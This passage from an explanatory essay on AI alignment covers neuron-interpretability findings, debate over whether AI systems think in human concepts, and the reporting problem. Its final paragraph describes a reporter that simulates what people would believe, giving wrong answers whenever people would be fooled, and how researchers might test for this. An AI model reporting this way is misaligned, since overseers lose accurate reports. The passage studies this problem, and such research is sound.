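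Recent research on neural networks' internals supports this expectation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata presents this general claim as a working hypothesis. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an older image network. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of language models, found that neurons behave predictably and that short descriptions can capture their behavior.

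This evidence makes it less likely that networks consist mostly of concepts people can't describe. It is weaker evidence that people can follow what thousands of neurons do together, or that a short description covers the rare cases that matter. Christiano and colleagues also find it plausible that AI systems will think in familiar terms, but they don't think anyone knows enough to rely on it. Hewitt and colleagues are more pessimistic and expect the gap to widen as systems exceed human abilities, because people can't yet describe how to do things they can't do. Their argument is strongest for specialized tasks such as predicting protein structures, where human text offers little guidance, and weaker for instructions about household objects.

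Shared data also doesn't solve the reporting problem. A predictor trained on people's writing may encode both where the diamond is and what people would believe about it. Christiano and colleagues point out that a reporter could use the predictor's model of people to simulate their answers. The system would then give the wrong answer when people would be fooled, even though it interpreted the question correctly. Researchers can test for this by staging cases in which they know what happened but the people who supply the training answers would be fooled. Success would be encouraging, but staged cases can include only tricks that the researchers understand.
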